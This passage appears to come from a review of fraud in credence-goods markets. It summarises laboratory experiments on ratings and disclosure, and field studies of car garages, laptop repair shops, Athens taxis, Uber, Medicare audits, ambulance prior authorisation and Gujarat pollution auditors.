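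In one experiment, 300 participants played a trust game for 20 rounds, usually with a different partner each time. Each player started every round with 10 points. The first could send some of his points to the second, and the experimenters tripled whatever he sent. The second player then decided how much to return. A sender could rate his partner, and later senders saw a summary of all the partner's ratings. In one version the sender could give a good rating, a bad rating or none. A second version allowed only good ratings or none, and a third only bad ratings or none.

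| Ratings allowed | Average points sent | Average share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | 7.04 | 51% |
| Good only | 6.07 | 46% |
| Bad only | 7.11 | 52% |

Removing bad ratings significantly reduced the amount sent, by 14 percent, but removing good ratings did no measurable harm. The share returned was significantly lower with only good ratings than with only bad ones, though neither differed significantly from the share in the full system.

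The missing information is only part of the problem, because players already returned a significantly smaller share in the first round, before any ratings existed, when nobody could give them a bad rating. Keser and Späth suggest that people fear a bad mark more than they want a good one. They also point out that in a system with only good ratings, nothing can cancel a good rating, so players who have one have less reason to earn more.

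A blank is also harder to interpret when only good ratings are allowed. In that version, players who received no rating after a transaction had returned 29 percent on average, about the same as those who got a bad rating in the full system. But the summary also counted a blank whenever a sender had sent nothing, so later senders could not tell whether a blank meant a disappointed sender or no transaction.

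The senders in Keser and Späth's experiment knew exactly how much they got back, and generally rated their partners accordingly. The experiment therefore applies mainly to undertreatment, which buyers also notice. A system without bad ratings discards the most useful reports of undertreatment.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

An expert can also do harm through biased advice alone. A common remedy is to make advisers disclose what they stand to gain. This is a weak form of verification, since the customer learns about the adviser's incentives but not whether the advice is right.

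Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in 2005 with jars of coins. Customers relied on an adviser's estimate to guess the value of the coins, and earned more the closer they came. Advisers who earned more when customers guessed higher inflated their estimates, and did so much more when customers knew about this incentive. Customers expected some exaggeration but allowed for too little of it, so disclosure left them worse off. One explanation is that advisers feel morally licensed to exaggerate once the customer has been warned.

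The advisers in that experiment had no reputation to lose, but the experts in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) did. The 72 participants played in groups of two customers and two experts, and the groups changed every round. The experts saw pictures of two jars and estimated the value of both. Each customer saw the experts' average star ratings, chose an expert, read that expert's two estimates and picked a jar. An expert earned 75 cents for each customer who chose him, and another 50 cents if the customer then picked jar A. Afterwards the customer learned the value of the chosen jar but received only a rough indication of the other jar's value, so he could never be sure that he had picked the better one. He then rated the expert from one to five stars.

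Half of the sessions kept the 50-cent bonus secret, and the other half disclosed it. Most jars appeared as jar A in one round and jar B in another, so Deck and Tracy could compare an expert's two estimates of the same jar. When the bonus was secret, experts valued a jar an average of 11 cents lower as jar A than as jar B, so they showed no sign of bias. When the bonus was disclosed, they valued a jar 52 cents higher as jar A.

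The second result is fragile. A simple test gives a p-value of 0.01, but it treats 300 pairs of estimates from 18 experts as independent. Allowing for repeated estimates by the same expert raises the p-value to 0.099. The effect of disclosure itself, a change from −11 to 52 cents, is about equally uncertain.

The experiment also does not show that ratings removed the bias, because every session had ratings. Inferring that they did requires a comparison with the 2005 experiment, in which advisers did a different task for different pay. Experts in the later experiment also had little incentive to raise their estimates for jar A. Raising the estimate by a dollar made a customer about 8 percentage points more likely to pick the jar, which was worth 4 cents to the expert. A one-star lead over the other expert made a customer about 32 points more likely to choose the higher-rated expert, which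 was worth 24 cents. Ratings might not restrain an adviser who earns a large commission on a single sale.

Even so, customers did not use the disclosure to protect themselves. For any pair of estimates, they were about ten percentage points more likely to pick jar A when they knew the expert would profit from it. Deck and Tracy suggest that customers may have wanted to help the expert. Average ratings hardly differed, at 3.40 stars with disclosure and 3.49 without. A bias of 52 cents on a jar worth almost 18 dollars is hard to notice, so customers could not punish it through their ratings.

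Disclosure can have other unintended effects. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Inderst and Ottaviani in which requiring advisers to disclose their commissions reduces the market share of more cost-efficient firms. They also report an experiment by Schneider and others (2016) in which some buyers received a hint about how serious their problem was. Buyers who expect a serious problem are more willing to believe an expensive recommendation, and when experts could see the hint, they cheated high-risk buyers more and low-risk buyers less.

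Promises seem to affect experts differently from disclosures. In an experiment by Beck and others (2013, also described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer), experts who had made a buyer a non-binding promise were less likely to undertreat or overcharge. A promise raises what the customer can fairly expect, while disclosure lowers it if it works as a licence. No experiment discussed here compares promises and disclosures in the same market.

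### Students and short games

Most participants in these experiments were young volunteers from university subject pools. Beck and others (2014) tested whether professionals behave differently by having 96 car mechanics play the expert in the standard market. Like students, the mechanics traded more efficiently under liability, and verifiability had no noticeable effect on them. They overtreated more than students at first, but the difference faded with repetition. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a similar result for medicine from Brosig-Koch and others (2016), in which practising doctors, medical students and other students all provided significantly more services when they earned a fee for each one. However, medical students seem to care more about patients than other students do.

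These comparisons support using students to test whether a rule change raises or lowers fraud, but they give less reason to trust the amount of fraud measured in the experiments. A 60 percent rate of undertreatment, for instance, depends on the costs, prices and outside option that the experimenters chose. Car mechanics have not yet taken part in the experiments on public records.

Participants also knew that the games were short, whereas a long-lived business has no comparable final stage. In the fixed-price markets of Mimra and colleagues, experts undertreated 28 percent of the relevant buyers in the first nine periods and 87 percent in the last seven, when the price of the expensive service was only 3.

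Deck and Tracy avoided a known last round by having the game continue with a probability of 75 percent after the fifth round of each block, so participants could expect three more rounds at that point. But each new block erased the old ratings, and all four blocks together lasted only 29 rounds. A garage's public record may take years to build up, and no laboratory game of 16 to 29 rounds can show whether customers would still accept a bad record in exchange for a lower price.

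## Field studies of reputation and online ratings

Unlike a laboratory game with a fixed end, a real garage has no known last round, but researchers learn little from an ordinary repair bill because only the mechanic knows what the car needed. In many field studies, researchers therefore create a problem and send undercover customers in with it.

### How undercover visits work

The researchers create one fault in a product that is in good condition, so they know the right repair and roughly what it should cost. The customers follow a script, pay the bill and bring the product back. To test a remedy, the researchers vary one thing about the customer, such as whether he seems likely to return, and assign the versions to experts at random.

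Auto Service World, a trade magazine, describes a test by the Automobile Protection Association, a Canadian consumer group. The association gave a 1999 minivan a new battery, starter, spark plugs and tires, loosened a battery cable, and told garages that the van sometimes failed to start. Any garage that recommended a new starter was selling an unnecessary repair.

The method has several limits. A garage that misses a fault may be incompetent rather than dishonest, so researchers choose faults that any professional should find. The results therefore provide little evidence about difficult diagnoses, where a lie is easier to pass off as an honest mistake. If a bill lists an unneeded part, someone has to examine the car to learn whether the garage fitted the part or only charged for it.

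Undercover customers are also usually strangers, so the visits don't show how experts treat people they have known for years. Researchers choose which experts to visit, whereas real customers may already avoid the worst ones. Each visit takes time and money, which keeps samples small. Researchers also can't create some needs, such as a heart condition in a healthy volunteer.

### The prospect of repeat business

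Henry Schneider, an economist at Cornell University, took a used Subaru with a loose battery cable and low coolant to 40 garages. He told them the car had failed to start a few times and asked for a thorough inspection. Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), a blog post about the test, reports that 27 garages told him about the cable and 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended costly repairs the car clearly did not need, such as a new starter motor. Schneider thought only 20 percent of the garages deserved a passing grade, according to Pew Research Center's *Expert Opinions* (2007).

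In the full study, *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), Schneider also tested whether garages treat a customer better if he may come back. He posed either as a customer staying in the area or as one moving away. Undertreatment and overtreatment were widespread, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly reduce either.

*What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) adds details from Schneider's paper, which pools data from two studies. Garages overcharged in 3 of 51 visits, by an average of 32 dollars. They were more likely to recommend repairs when they had spare capacity. The prospect of repeat business did affect the diagnosis fee, the part of the bill that customers can most easily compare across garages.

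The study could have missed a moderate benefit. If 20 garages saw each kind of customer and about half of the garages did something wrong, the rates in the two groups would have had to differ by about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. Theory also gives little reason to expect less overtreatment, since customers rarely notice it. The missed coolant is more surprising, because a local customer whose engine later overheated might well blame the garage that had just inspected it.

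Rasch and Waibel compared garages using tests that the ADAC, Germany's largest automobile club, ran in 2006 and from 2008 to 2010. The club put the same five faults in members' cars, including a broken licence plate lamp and low coolant, and sent the cars for inspection at garages near the owners' homes. It counted a garage as overcharging if the garage billed for repairs it had not done. The 134 garages in the main analysis found 4.2 of the five faults on average, and six of them, or 4.5 percent, overcharged. The true rate may be higher because the club did not count inflated prices for completed repairs.

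Rasch and Waibel used a location within 1.5 kilometres of a motorway as a sign that a garage has little repeat business. The club tows cars that break down there to the nearest garage, whose owner may never see the driver again. Their figures imply that 3 of the 38 garages near a motorway overcharged, compared with 3 of the other 96. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). After controlling for competition, competence and finances, they estimated that being near a motorway raised the probability of overcharging by 7.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant. But the effect was no longer significant when they added 25 garages from a single chain and had to drop the control for finances.

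The motorway is also an imperfect measure for this test, because the club's cars belonged to local people. At most, it can detect a habit of cheating that garages developed while serving passing drivers. In the published version, Rasch and Waibel (2018) treat reputation only as a control variable and draw a conclusion only about competition.

The garages' accounts provide better evidence that future business matters. Of the 18 garages whose debts exceeded their assets, three overcharged, compared with three of the other 116. A garage that may soon close has less future business to lose, but it may also need the money more.

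Competition seemed to reduce overcharging. Only one of the 67 garages with the most competitors nearby overcharged, compared with five of the other 67. Rasch and Waibel explain that nearby rivals make a second opinion cheaper. In the laboratory, by contrast, competition on price had made experts cheat more. The findings may be compatible, because most carmakers prescribe a price range for inspections, which limited how much German garages could compete on price. But with only six cases of overcharging, a different bill from two or three garages could have changed any of these results.

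Customers may also reward something other than honesty. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* studies vehicle emission inspections in California, where drivers learn at once whether their car has passed. Drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and firms that failed more cars attracted fewer customers overall. These strong incentives discourage inspectors from inventing faults to sell repairs, but they also penalize inspectors who correctly fail polluting cars. Rasch and Waibel mention a study by Bennett and others (2013) in which competition between emission testers increased fraud, because the customer and the tester both gained from a false pass.

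### Customers who suggest a diagnosis

In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) studied two kinds of information that customers can find online: clues about what is wrong with their computer, and other customers' ratings of repair shops.

The researchers bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and slightly loosened the memory modules. The laptops would not start and only beeped. Web pages explaining such beeps listed a memory problem as the first possible cause and a faulty main board as the second. A technician who opened the laptop would immediately see the loose modules and only need to push them back in. They later surveyed 30 repair shops, and 28 said the fault was easy or very easy to diagnose.

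Between November 2015 and July 2016, undercover customers took the laptops to 119 shops in five German cities. Each shop had already received an email about the repair, and the researchers varied what the email said.

| What the email added | Average repair price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the cost | €38 |
| A guess that the memory was the problem (correct) | €45 |
| A request to call first if the repair would cost more than €50 | €47 |
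| A guess that the main board was the problem (wrong) | €85, or €67 without one bill of €450 |
| A request to call first if the repair would cost more than €200 | €87 |

Neither the correct guess nor the low limit lowered the price. About a third of the shops given the low limit charged more than 50 euros anyway. The wrong guess and the high limit raised the price significantly, although 26 of the 30 surveyed shops said a wrong guess would probably or certainly not make the repair take longer.

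Part of the increase came from work that the laptop did not need. In the first three versions, 5 of 71 shops claimed to have done such work, compared with 10 of 46 in the last two. This work cost an average of 74 euros in the first three versions and 174 euros in the last two.

A customer who finds two possible causes online cannot tell which is right. If each were equally likely, a customer who told the shop his guess would pay about 18 euros more on average than one who said nothing, even with the 450-euro bill excluded. From a wrong guess, the shop learns that the customer cannot check the diagnosis, and it gets an expensive explanation that he already believes. Kerschbamer and colleagues therefore advise customers not to share vague guesses or price limits, at least when the problem is easy for a professional to diagnose.

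### Ratings of repair shops

After these visits, the researchers looked up the shops' ratings on Yelp and Google. Shops with more negative ratings had charged more. The researchers estimated that a shop with one negative rating charged about 16 euros more than a similar shop with none. The badly rated shops also raised their prices the most when customers made a wrong guess or set a high limit. This suggests that they were taking advantage of uninformed customers and were not simply expensive.

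The researchers had not planned this comparison, so they repeated it in Berlin in 2017. They sent customers whose laptops had the same fault to all 58 repair shops there that had at least three reviews. Every shop fixed the laptop. Shops with below-median ratings charged 59.52 euros on average, while the better-rated half charged 43.48 euros, or 27 percent less. The difference was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test for higher prices at the lower-rated shops.

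A customer in Berlin could therefore have saved about 16 euros by choosing from the better-rated half. But the study does not show that ratings made any shop more honest. The undercover customers visited every shop without mentioning ratings, and the ratings were not randomly assigned. The wish for good reviews may have kept some shops honest, or those shops may have been honest anyway and their customers liked them. In the second case, ratings help the people who read them but do not reduce fraud against anyone else.

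Ratings predict fair prices, which is surprising because most customers cannot tell whether a repair was necessary. To find out what reviewers were judging, two research assistants each coded about 3,000 reviews of the Berlin shops. About 36 percent of the reviews called the staff friendly, 33 percent called them competent, 26 percent called the shop cheap and 22 percent commented on speed. Only 4 or 5 percent of reviews mentioned a high price, unfriendly staff or a failed repair.

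Unfriendliness and failed repairs best explained the star ratings. A complaint about unfriendly staff was associated with a rating 1.6 stars lower in one assistant's data and 2.6 stars lower in the other's. For a failed repair, the differences were 1.5 and 2.9 stars. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that reviewers mainly judge what they can observe, and that shops that do well on these points also tend to cheat less in ways customers can't observe.

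However, customers can see the price, even if they cannot tell whether it is fair. Complaints about high prices lowered ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 stars and ranked third or fourth among the nine features in explaining the ratings. Some of the link between ratings and prices may therefore arise because customers rate shops higher for being cheap.

Ratings can thus reflect failed repairs and sometimes high bills, but usually not unneeded work if the laptop runs afterward. Friendliness could also become a weaker sign of honesty if more customers relied on ratings, because a dishonest shop can train its staff to be friendlier without charging less.

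High ratings might have led to higher prices instead. Kerschbamer and colleagues note that eBay sellers with good reputations often charge more for identical products. They suggest that choosing an expert requires more trust than buying a product, so a good reputation may be worth more to a repair shop, which protects it instead of using it to charge more. They consider this explanation plausible but untested.

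### Fake and filtered reviews

A shop can also get good ratings by writing them itself or asking friends to. Yelp uses software to choose which reviews to recommend, based mainly on their quality, their reliability and how active the reviewer is. It recommended 241 of the Berlin shops' 1,066 reviews. Of the rest, 76 percent gave five stars, compared with 54 percent of the recommended reviews.

A shop with nine positive reviews that Yelp recommended charged an estimated 39 euros or so less than a similar shop with none, while a shop with nine positive reviews that Yelp had not recommended charged an estimated 35 euros or so more. Negative recommended reviews also went with higher prices, but negative reviews that Yelp had not recommended did not predict prices. Google did not separate its reviews in this way. Its positive reviews went with lower prices, and its negative ones did not significantly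 predict prices.

These results fit the idea that dishonest shops buy or invent praise, but the researchers did not establish that any particular review was fake. A genuine customer who has never reviewed anything else may also fail Yelp's test. The exact amounts are unreliable because the researchers estimated the effects of nine features from only 58 shops.

The Berlin reviews also date from 2017 or earlier, when someone usually had to write each fake review by hand. Language models have since made it easy to produce many varied, plausible reviews, so filters that worked then may not work as well now.

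### Sharing information about veterinarians

Hasanain, Khan and Rezaee (2023) gave some farmers in Pakistan information about veterinarians who artificially inseminate cows. A farmer eventually learns whether the cow is pregnant, but a failure may be due to bad luck. Suppose a careful veterinarian succeeds seven times in ten and a careless one five times in ten. If the two types are equally common, one failure raises the probability that the veterinarian is careless only from 50 to about 63 percent. After 100 inseminations each, the careful one would have about 20 more successes, a gap that is hard to explain by luck. No single farmer sees that many inseminations, but farmers can pool their results in a shared record.

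J-PAL, a research centre that runs and promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, summarises the experiment in *The Effects of Crowdsourced Information Sharing on Farmers and Agricultural Markets*. Farmers who learned about the quality and prices of local providers had higher success rates afterwards. The researchers estimate that the increase could give each of these farmers 3 percent more calves a year, worth nearly half of one month's median income.

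The farmers did not achieve this by switching to better veterinarians. The researchers argue that the information strengthened the farmers' bargaining position. A farmer who knows other providers' prices and success rates can more credibly threaten to leave, which gives the veterinarian a reason to take more care.

On average, informed farmers did not pay more for the better service. There is some evidence that farmers who discovered their veterinarian was worse than they had thought negotiated a lower price. In the laboratory, experts with bad records also kept customers by charging less, which weakened their incentive to improve. In Pakistan, service improved overall, so discounts evidently did not cancel the benefit.

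This experiment tested reputation in a favourable case, because every farmer knew what he wanted and eventually saw the result.

### Mobile-money agents in Ghana

Mobile-money agents are small vendors who exchange cash for money that customers hold on their phones. Each transaction has an official fee, but many customers do not know it, and some agents charge more. J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana* cites earlier research that found misconduct rates as high as 32 percent in Uganda and 42 percent in Nigeria. Customers who do not know the official fee cannot tell an honest agent from a dishonest one, so reputation may not deter overcharging as it should in principle.

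Annan (2025), in *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, tested programmes that gave information to both sides of local mobile-money markets. Misconduct fell by 21 percentage points, or 72 percent, which implies that it went from about 29 percent to about 8 percent. Annan attributes this partly to more accurate beliefs among consumers.

Customers benefited without having to find new vendors, because the existing ones changed their behaviour. Customers paid less in unauthorised charges, and the vendors' revenue rose as people used the service more. Vendors as a group did better under honest trade, as one would expect if fear of fraud had been keeping customers away.

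Information about fees works partly as verification. The customer already knows how much cash he received and what he paid, so he only needs the official fee to detect overcharging. He can then take his business elsewhere and warn others. The large effect in Ghana therefore supports using verification and reputation together, but only for overcharging against a published price, and not for a service like car repair, where no official list shows what each customer's car needs.

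In a later experiment in rural Ghana, researchers tested competition by adding either one or three vendors in each selected place, increasing the number there by 25 or 70 percent. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services* reports that misconduct fell by 50 percent. As with car inspections in Germany, vendors had little room to undercut one another's official prices, so they had to compete in other ways, such as by being honest.

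Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Rating Mobile Financial Services Providers Reduce Overcharging Practices*, listed as in progress, tests ratings more directly, using about 4,800 volunteer undercover customers in Bangladesh and Uganda.

### Taxis in Athens

When a passenger does not know the city, a taxi driver can overtreat him by taking a detour or overcharge him by inflating the fare. A passenger who arrives at the right address can easily miss both.

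In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent three undercover passengers along the same route in Athens, in separate taxis and at almost the same time, so that traffic and weather were the same for each. The first acted as a local and named only the destination, in Greek. The second said in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. Each carried a GPS recorder, which let the researchers compare the three routes and calculate the correct fare for each ride.

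Kerschbamer and Sutter, two of the researchers, reported in a 2017 survey that the passengers took 348 rides averaging 13 kilometres. Drivers took foreigners and out-of-town Greeks on longer routes than locals, and the detours made up about 5 percent of the distance. Drivers overcharged 23 percent of the foreigners but only 6 percent of the Greek passengers, including those from out of town. Fares are the same throughout Greece, so Greek visitors would usually know the tariff even if they did not know the streets.

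Overcharging cost its victims about 3 euros, while detours cost less than 1 euro on average. Drivers may also have been more willing to cheat foreigners than fellow Greeks, and the experiment cannot separate that motive from the foreigners' ignorance of the tariff. Passengers' apparent income had no effect on fraud.

Athens had about 14,000 taxi drivers, so a driver had almost no chance of meeting the same passenger again. Even so, 77 percent of foreigners paid the correct fare for the route they took. Reputation cannot explain this honesty, so it may not account for all good behaviour in markets where reputations do exist.

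The meter let passengers verify the fare in principle, but only if they understood the tariff. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest telling the driver which route to take. A passenger with a map on his phone can see whether the driver follows it. The advice to keep quiet in a computer shop differs because the laptop owner had only a guess and could not check the repair.

### Ratings and recorded routes on Uber

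Ride-hailing services such as Uber combine reputation with verification. Passengers rate their drivers, and the app records the route, so a passenger who suspects a detour has evidence for a complaint. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2021) compares Uber drivers with taxi drivers on trips that had the same best route. It also examines drivers who switched from taxis to Uber, because the two services might attract different kinds of people.

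They found that taxi drivers took detours of about 7 percent on airport routes, and longer ones with passengers from out of town. The detours also made the trips slower, so the drivers were not just avoiding traffic. Uber drivers took detours on airport routes too, and were more likely to do so when surge pricing, which raises fares at times of high demand, was high. A longer route is tempting then because each extra kilometre pays more than it would on a later trip at the normal price.

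Ratings and recorded routes cannot have been enough to stop these detours, since Uber drivers were subject to both during surges too. For the rest of the improvement over taxis, the recorded route seems more important than ratings. Taxi drivers took the longest detours with passengers who did not know the city, and those passengers could not have given a bad rating for a detour they did not notice. With a recorded route, they can compare the trip with a map afterwards, and the company can check whether a complaint is justified.

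The numbers of complaints and refunds support the same conclusion. VoxEU's *How digital platforms reduce moral hazard* reports that passengers in New York City rated 73.5 percent of trips on UberX, Uber's standard service. Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, whereas taxi passengers complained about only one trip in 6,356. A refund removes the driver's gain from a particular detour, while one low rating barely changes the driver's average. But passengers may get refunds for reasons other than detours, so these figures do not show how many detours the record deterred.

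Ratings may still have helped. A passenger who sees on the map that the driver is going the wrong way can give him one star without complaining, and a driver with enough low ratings could lose future work. In that case the two remedies work together, because the recorded route makes the rating more informative. Comparing Uber with taxis cannot separate the effects of ratings and recorded routes, because Uber introduced both at once, along with an easy way to complain. An experiment to separate them would have to let some passengers rate their drivers without seeing the route, and let others see the route without giving a rating.

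## Field studies of audits, inspections and second opinions

Uber's app records every route, so checking a suspicious trip costs very little. In most markets, though, another expert has to examine the job. Judging whether a patient needed a hospital bed takes medical training, and measuring what comes out of a factory chimney takes special equipment. Such checks can greatly reduce unnecessary work, but their effect depends largely on who chooses and pays the expert doing the checking.

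### Auditing hospital admissions

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for each inpatient stay. The amount depends mainly on the diagnosis and treatment, and usually not on the length of the stay. Short stays are therefore very profitable. Relative to the hospital's costs, Medicare paid about twice as much for them as for longer stays. Medicare also covers most of the bill, so patients have little financial reason to question an admission.

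In 2011 Medicare told four private firms, each covering one region of the country, to start looking for unnecessary hospital admissions. Shi (2023) studied these audits in *Monitoring for Waste*. Each firm used software to pick out suspicious claims, and in most cases a nurse or medical coder then read the patient's records. If the reviewer judged the admission unnecessary, the hospital had to return the payment but faced no further penalty. The firm earned 9 to 12.5 percent of the returned payment if the decision survived any appeal.

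At the programme's peak, the firms audited 4 percent of admissions. If they had picked admissions at random, a hospital would have had at most a 4 percent chance of losing the payment for an unnecessary one, which is a weak deterrent. The firms instead targeted the admissions that looked most doubtful, which raised the risk for those admissions.

Targeting also makes the effect hard to measure, because the hospitals the firms audited most may have differed from the rest in other ways. But some firms were much stricter than others, so Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of a regional border with their neighbours on the other side. She measured the strictness each hospital faced by the audit rate of the other hospitals in its state, so that the hospital's own behaviour would not affect the measure.

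Where the firms audited one more admission in every hundred in 2011, hospitals admitted 1.9 percent fewer patients by 2012. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6 percent, while the change in longer stays was small and not statistically significant. However, the fall in all admissions averaged about 1.5 percent over 2011 to 2015 and was not statistically significant.

Shi estimates that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits. In the lower estimate, 89 percent of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and 11 percent from payments that the firms recovered. Policymakers counted only the recovered payments when they judged whether the programme was worth its cost, so they missed most of the savings.

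Hospitals also spent about $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. That is roughly $5 for each dollar Medicare spent on auditing, so the savings were four to five times the combined cost of auditing and compliance. Most of this compliance spending came in a single year, 2011. Some of it probably went on software that checks a patient's record against the insurer's rules while staff decide whether to admit the patient. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install this software.

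Admissions stayed low after Medicare cut back the audits in 2014 and 2015. Hospitals may have kept using the software, or they may have feared later audits, because the auditing firms could review admissions from the previous three years.

Many of the unnecessary admissions were probably careless rather than fraudulent. The full decline took about two years, whereas Medicare spending has dropped almost immediately after crackdowns on deliberate fraud. A hospital that is paid for every admission has little reason to find out which ones are unnecessary, and the audits gave hospitals a reason to check.

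### Whether patients suffered

Fewer admissions are an improvement only if the patients did not need them. To test this, Shi used a 2013 Medicare rule that exempted patients from these audits if their time in hospital included at least two midnights. A patient who arrived at the emergency department at 11 p.m. would reach the second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrived at 1 a.m. would need 47 hours. Admitting the later patient therefore carried a higher risk of an audit.

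Shi compared how hospitals in Florida treated the two groups before and after the rule. Patients who arrived after midnight became 0.7 percentage points less likely to be admitted and 0.7 points more likely to stay for observation, which Medicare classes as outpatient care. Among patients of middling severity, the admission rate fell by 5 percentage points, or about a quarter. Neither these patients nor the group as a whole returned to hospital more often within 30 days.

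This is good evidence that the admissions were of little value, but it covers only one kind of harm. The Florida data did not record deaths, and a patient who died at home would not have returned. A separate comparison of hospitals found no change in deaths within 30 days, but Shi treats this result as only suggestive because Medicare's data on emergency visits are unreliable. Neither test would detect a slower decline in health.

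Medicare's savings are also larger than the gain to society. If a hospital receives $6,000 for a stay that costs it $4,000, cancelling the stay saves Medicare $6,000 but saves only $4,000 worth of staff time and supplies. The other $2,000 is profit the hospital loses. Patients kept for observation instead still need beds and nurses, which reduces the gain further.

### Approval before the service

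An audit after the event has to recover money the expert has already received. Under prior authorisation, the insurer decides whether the buyer needs the service before agreeing to pay for it. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compared prior authorisation with lawsuits in the case of patients who travel regularly to dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood when the kidneys fail.

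Between 2003 and 2017, Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million ambulance rides to and from dialysis, or about $205 per ride. Moist (2026), in an article also called *Ambulance Taxis*, explains that Medicare's rules allow payment only if the patient has no other safe way to travel. Many of the patients did not meet that condition and were in effect using the ambulance as a free taxi. This overtreatment suits both sides, since the company gets paid and the patient gets a ride.

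*Ambulance Taxis*, published by Microeconomic Insights, notes that economists have often expected targeted lawsuits to be cheaper and more effective than rules that apply to everyone. Prior authorisation and the lawsuits reached different parts of the country at different times, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each.

Prior authorisation had a much larger effect than criminal enforcement. Eliason and colleagues found that the number of rides and the number of companies providing them fell sharply, while patients' health did not change. They conclude that most rides were not medically necessary. The result supports this most directly for the rides that stopped, since patients who kept their ambulances may well have needed them.

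One likely reason for the difference is that a small ambulance company can close before prosecutors recover much of the money. Prior authorisation does not depend on a penalty, because a company that cannot show the need for a ride is never paid for it.

Dialysis transport is also unusually well suited to prior authorisation, because patients travel on a fixed schedule, often three times a week, and one decision can cover many rides. At $205 each, three rides a week cost about $32,000 a year, which would justify a fairly careful review. Prior authorisation would work badly for a patient with sudden chest pain, who cannot wait for an answer. It also burdens every honest applicant, whereas an auditor can leave most of them alone.

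### Pollution auditors chosen by the plants

Medicare pays for both the checks and the care, so it benefits when the checks are accurate. In many markets, the party being audited hires the auditor instead. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing this arrangement would make auditors more honest.

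Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, then reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules included safeguards, such as barring auditors from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and allowing the regulator to withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports.

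In practice, plants could buy a favourable report. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use against polluters and gave them little more than a formal review.

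Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
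- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated measurements at some plants that had hired their own auditors. The table compares the results, with "just below the limit" meaning 75 to 100 percent of the legal maximum.

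| Measure | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Reporting a figure just below the limit was a convenient way to lie, since it showed compliance without looking implausibly low.

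The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though some results were still made up, as the 39 percent in the table shows. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

More honest reports also led plants to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the other group, and capping their most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues had reason to think those readings were genuine.

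The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases when a plant exceeded it by less than half. If the regulator had never punished anyone, honest auditing would probably have changed the reports without reducing pollution.

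Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was about $7,300. They call these figures tentative because the estimates of both the damage from pollution and the cost of reducing it are rough.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants with assigned auditors, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else that happened at the same time could explain the jump.

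The parts also seem to depend on one another. Higher pay alone would give a dishonest auditor more money for the same false report. Repeat measurements would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors with a "reputation for leniency," as Duflo and colleagues call it, would still get more work. With random assignment alone, auditors could still save money by skipping the measurements.

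The bonus put at most 17,500 rupees, or about $350, at stake on each audit. A plant at risk of losing its electricity would pay more than that for a clean report, so it is somewhat surprising that bribery did not undo the reform. Plants may have found it harder to bribe auditors they did not choose, and auditors also risked losing their certificates. The experiment lasted only two years, and plants might eventually have learned to bribe the new auditors or the engineers who checked them.

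### Drivers who want their cars to pass

Vehicle inspectors in California had a similar conflict of interest, but their customers were ordinary drivers. A driver needs a certificate to register a car, gains almost nothing personally from lower emissions, and can choose any licensed station. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that customers could generally give inspectors an incentive to help their cars pass.

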